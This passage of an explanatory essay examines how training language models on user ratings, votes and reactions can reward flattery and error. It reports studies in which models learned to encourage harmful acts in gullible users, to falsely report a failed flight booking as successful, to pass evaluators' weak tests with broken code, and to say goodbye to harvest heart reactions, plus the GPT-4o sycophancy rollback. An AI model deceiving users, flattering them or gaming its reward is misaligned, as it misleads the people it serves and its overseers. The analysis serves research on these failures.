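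This is the clearest evidence that immediate feedback can reward a convincing falsehood, but the customer in the experiment had almost no way to check the chatbot's claims. Real shoppers can read the product page, and many have some idea of what 8K costs. A language model playing the customer also gave the ratings used in training, so the experiment can't show how strongly real customers' ratings would have pushed the chatbot towards lying.

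### A few users who are easily influenced

The checking formula assumes that all users check at the same rate, d. If 98% of users instead check 30% of the time, the other 2% never check, and a is 0.4, the correct answer wins nearly 58% of all votes but only 40% of the votes from users who never check. A policy that can recognise those users from the conversation could learn to answer them differently.

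In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that training on user ratings can favour appeal over correctness. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than pairs, with language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do it. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

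In another setting, a flight-booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to report a successful booking. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in that weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety tests.

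Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so these results show what training can produce but not how often this happens in practice. They argue that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones for the same thing to happen. Side-by-side choices carry the same risk as thumbs ratings if the stored conversation reveals who is choosing.

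### Rewarding replies

With implicit feedback, nobody judges the answer. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. They trained several models to predict how users would react to a message. Without retraining BlenderBot itself, they then had it write 20 candidate messages and kept the one with the best predicted reaction.

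| Reaction rewarded | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages | Lead over BlenderBot's usual messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 points |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 points |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

The last column is the share of comparisons that the new messages won minus the share they lost, as judged by paid crowd workers. Selecting messages that got any reply made the chatbot more provocative, and people didn't like it any more than before. Selecting messages that got joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages. The users and conversations were the same in both cases, so whether the chatbot behaved better or worse depended on which reaction the researchers counted.

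The study concerns small talk with a weak model and did not measure factual accuracy. It is mainly relevant to developers who treat a continued conversation as approval. A user given a wrong formula for an average may well reply, because they have to ask why the result is off.

### Improvements from user conversations

Feedback from users can also improve models. Jin and colleagues had a model revise answers using users' written complaints, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. Ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time.

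The complaints themselves added only about half a point to the win rate in AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers and adjusts for their length. The win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2% when the model saw the complaints while rewriting the answers, and to 34.7% when it did not. The complaints helped more with fitting answers to individual users. The gains also depended on filtering. Training on the revised answers improved the scores by around 20 points when a reward model had removed the weak ones, but by only about 3 points without this step.

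A further experiment measured correctness directly. After training on mathematics conversations in which a user pointed out the faulty step, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Two of the tests went beyond mathematics, so the gain wasn't confined to that subject. But the researchers simulated the users and based their complaints on solutions in which people had already marked each step as right or wrong, which amounts to setting d to 1. The experiment shows that short, accurate complaints are useful for training, but it didn't test whether real users would find the faulty step.

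| Experiment | Source of the training signal | Who judged the result | Model trained or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Human judgements and votes; easy tests for programs | 45 paid evaluators | Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated customers | 200 people | Llama-3-8B |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Language models | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2 |
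| Pang and colleagues | Real users' replies | Crowd workers and GPT-3.5 | BlenderBot, 3 billion parameters |
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' complaints; simulated ones for mathematics | Ten people, language models and tests | Llama-3.1-8B |

All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. A current assistant makes fewer mistakes, so by the earlier calculation it has less accuracy to lose. But the mistakes it still makes are probably harder to spot, which lowers d. The experiments can't show which effect is larger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that real complaints from users helped a Gemini 3 model fix problems it had not fixed on its own, so users still notice things that newer models miss.

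### Outcomes, tests and help for the judge

Waiting for the outcome raises d, the share of users who detect the mistake, because some who didn't check before choosing find out later. If 10% of users check at first and 40% of the others choose the right answer anyway (a = 0.4), only about 7% of those others would have to discover the mistake and have their choice corrected for the right answer to be chosen as often as the wrong one. If a is 0.25, 26% would have to.

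Many mistakes are never discovered, though. An average that wrongly includes zeros can still look plausible. In Liang and colleagues' shop, customers who bought nothing learned nothing more about the televisions, so they would not have discovered that a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable one. Simulating the outcome avoids waiting for the real one, and the chatbot's persuasiveness can't improve the simulated outcome if the simulator never sees the conversation. But the simulator needs the relevant facts. A complete table of features was available for the shop, but no such table exists for advice about a landlord.

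Where a computer can check answers, the developer can set d to 1. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of predicted approval, accuracy rose, and the model's remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. But an incomplete check, like a quick vote, rewards any answer that passes it, right or wrong. In their programming experiment, a model trained on the two easiest tests wrote one program that passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program for the same task. Yet the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators thought of, while the original model's program often failed the first one.

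It is less certain that checking answers in one subject makes a model more truthful in others. Jin and colleagues' gains on science questions are encouraging, as are Liang and colleagues' improved results on general tests of truthfulness, even though all the training took place in the shop. However, a reward model could instead learn that correctness matters in code and friendliness in letters, because the training data would support that too.

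A developer can also help users judge answers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail. The participants got better at predicting its errors, but there was no measurable improvement in the accuracy of people and model working together. A user who knows that a model is weak at arithmetic knows when to check, but still has to do the sum. Explanations may even backfire. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on an answer more, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. Sources can help only if users open them, which arena voters apparently seldom do.

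An AI assistant could do the checking instead, but it is less reliable on errors it can't fix itself, which is where users most need help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to choose between a revision that had fixed a planted error and one that had not. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it could not. Even at the lower rate, the assistant would be a large improvement on a user who checks one answer in ten, as long as it doesn't miss the same errors as the policy. It may well miss them if both models come from the same developer and learned from the same data.

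Finally, a developer can leave d unchanged and reduce the reward for appeal. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with the 46% win rate, subtracting 0.16 points from the wrong answer's score would be enough if its appeal came from agreeing with the user. They did not test the penalty, and it only keeps the policy from becoming more sycophantic than the starting model. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which users are mistaken, because applying it to every prompt would penalise answers that agree with users who are right.

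## What happened when developers optimised for users' votes

The laboratory experiments used small models and mostly simulated users. Large developers have also optimised models for the approval of real people, and the results of a few attempts are public.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives an example. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential".

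OpenAI later explained that it trains such models with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. These reflect, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

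Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an example shows how two changes could favour flattery only in combination. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below a frank one on the main signal, the thumbs signal adds 0.7 points in favour of flattery, and some other change adds 0.5. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.

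According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated found a simpler cause: OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI used side-by-side choices later, when deciding what to launch. It tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Four employees told The New York Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's account gives no separate result for the side-by-side choices, and "preferred" may partly refer to thumbs ratings. But OpenAI described the tests as positive, which it probably wouldn't have done if the side-by-side choices had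 gone clearly against HH.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought something was off, because it prolonged the conversation and validated the user too readily. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this impression, and it released HH because users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The thumbs ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic, and the live tests, including side-by-side choices, failed to reveal it, as we would expect if both reflect the same taste for agreeable answers. More surprisingly, the return rate also favoured HH, although it takes days to measure. But a few days may not be enough to expose flattery, since someone whose business plan the assistant has praised may go on believing the praise for months.

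Users complained as soon as HH was public. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most people disliked the model. HH also can't have caused much of the more serious harm that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was the default for only a few days.

Neither account gives HH's accuracy. OpenAI writes that its offline tests, which include mathematics and coding, "generally looked good", and HH came from a shortlist of versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Its accuracy on questions like those in mathematics and coding therefore probably didn't fall. GG, the version OpenAI went back to, had improved in mathematics, science and coding, yet Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, included it among the updates that had become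 too sycophantic. A model can evidently get better at questions with a checkable answer while becoming more flattering. Neither account includes a measure of accuracy when the user is wrong and hopes to be told they are right.

### What OpenAI changed

Late on the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

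In May OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the live tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it called "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Three months later the company reported that it was training GPT-5's router partly on preference rates.

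Users' approval also remained commercially important. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had also done well on whether users returned, which OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

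### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's work with heart reactions includes the comparison missing from OpenAI's account. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, varying only how strongly the training rewarded hearts. All three versions also had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), both learned from expert annotators' choices. The heart reward, weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3, came from a model that predicts whether a user will put a heart on a message. The team then randomly assigned users of Meta's assistant to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

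| Result | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The researchers put the true gain between 19% and 37%, but they treated every prompt as independent. One user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

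The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

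This is a clear case of a model gaming its reward, but the farewells account for little of the gain. The share of messages with "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points. If those messages still received twice the usual number of hearts, the increase would have raised the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%, compared with the actual rise of 28%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

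Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. If the gap of 0.25 points applied to every prompt, the helpfulness reward model's scores would imply that the version trained without hearts beats the version with the highest weight on hearts 56% of the time. It would beat the version with the lower weight 52% of the time.

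Training for hearts could cause this loss even if hearts and helpfulness don't conflict. The researchers found that the two rewards generally rose together, and they suggest that a model has only a limited amount of training to divide among its goals. To test whether conflict or limited training caused the loss, they could have trained another version with an extra reward unrelated to users' reactions. If its helpfulness had fallen just as much, the loss would not be specific to hearts.

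The study did not measure whether the finished models' answers were correct. The helpfulness score covers reasoning tasks, but it predicts annotators' preferences. The researchers noticed that the heart reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded it was probably useful only for tone and style. Training on such a reward lowers accuracy only where the friendlier answer is more often the wrong one.

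Meta also tested the heart reward model as a way to check new models before launch. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of factuality and safety. If the score were the only check, HH would probably have passed it as easily as it passed OpenAI's live tests.

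The researchers suggest a remedy for the farewells but did not test it. A developer could count hearts only for answers that score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the rewards together. A goodbye would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to gibberish.

### Two versions of Llama 4

In the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena, then called LMArena. But the entry was not the version Meta had released to the public. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

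Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes, and tightened its rules. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by attributing the arena score to "an experimental chat version". Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

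Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top. In the passage Willison quotes, he added that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". He did not explain what the tuning involved, so it isn't clear whether Meta trained on users' votes, annotators' choices or something else.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the style of the two versions, scoring each difference on a scale from −1 to 1. The arena version was much wordier (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95). It also complimented users on their prompts far more often (0.92), a habit ChatGPT users were complaining about at the time. It was slightly worse at following the format the user asked for (−0.14).

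Controlling for style lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain just part of the gap between it and the released version, which ranked 32nd. The experimental version also lost places when Arena controlled for emoji and positive tone as well as style. The rest of the gap could come from better content, or from friendliness that the regression didn't capture. Technical problems may also have held back the released version. Meta's head of generative AI said early users saw uneven quality because the implementations still needed to be stabilised. The gap in rank also looks larger than it is, because neighbouring models often have very close scores.

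None of this shows whether the tuning made the answers less accurate. The released model did well on standard tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, but those results don't apply to the experimental version. Meta didn't release that version, so outsiders couldn't run the same tests on it. Researchers could still take the factual questions from the published comparisons, check the experimental version's answers and ask the released model the same questions.

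### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had tested other versions on the arena too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google there between January and March 2025. The researchers identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it, a method that can misidentify them, and Meta's count was probably unusually high because the company was preparing to launch Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the same ranking.

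Arena published a score only for the model the developer released. A developer who tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score can gain from real differences between the versions and from luck, because every score is partly due to chance.

The gain from luck is small. After 3,000 votes, a score typically misses its true value by about 6 points. By the paper's formula, the best of N equally good versions will exceed that value by roughly

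6.3 × √(2 ln N)

or 18 points when N is 50. In its reply to the paper, Arena put the figure at about 11 points. The formula overstates the gain somewhat when N is this small, which explains part of the difference. On the arena's scale, 174 points correspond to one Bradley–Terry point, so a model with an undeserved 11 points would appear to win 51.6% of its votes against an equal, and one with 18 points 52.6%. The advantage also disappears as new votes come in. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if more than ten models had been in testing at the same time.

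Real differences between versions can matter more. If the versions' true scores typically differ from their average by 20 points, the best of 50 should be about 56 points above the average, enough to beat an average version 58% of the time. More votes don't remove this gain, because voters really do prefer that version. Arena sees this as an advantage of testing because it helps developers find their best models, but "best" here means the version that voters like most. Picking that version out of 27 has much the same effect as training on the votes, and if voters overlook mistakes, it can favour the most appealing version over the most accurate. The 20-point spread is only an assumption, and Arena objected that a simulation behind the paper's much larger estimate of 100 points also relied on an assumption.

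The researchers also tried this on the arena. They entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is right, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to the paper had skipped this point. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

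Arena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since the start of that year. The dispute was about fairness and statistics, and neither side tested whether the versions voters preferred were also more accurate.

### Training on arena conversations

Private testing also provides training data, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the arena sends to it. When Cohere went from one test version to three, the share of the arena's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Those prompts help to predict later ones, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

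To test how useful such data are, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The training runs were equally long, but arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The researchers then used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

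| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but not because the models knew more. Their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not fall steadily as the share of arena data grew, and the model with the most arena data scored only 0.6 points below the one with none.

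This doesn't show whether their answers in conversation became more or less accurate. Before fine-tuning, a model has already gained most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, so 1,300 further training steps were unlikely to change it much. A model also can't pad an answer with invented details or agree with a mistaken user in a multiple-choice test.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its ranking of models correlates 98.6% with the arena's. But that agreement may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, and an AI judge may not reward the same qualities that human voters do.

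The experiment also does not isolate the effect of votes. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and did not train on preference pairs. The gain could come from practice with the kinds of prompts that arena visitors write, or from imitating answers by stronger models. To measure the effect of the votes, researchers could train one model on the winning answers and another on the losing answers to the same prompts. A difference in the models' accuracy on factual questions would show whether the voters' choices had helped or harmed accuracy.
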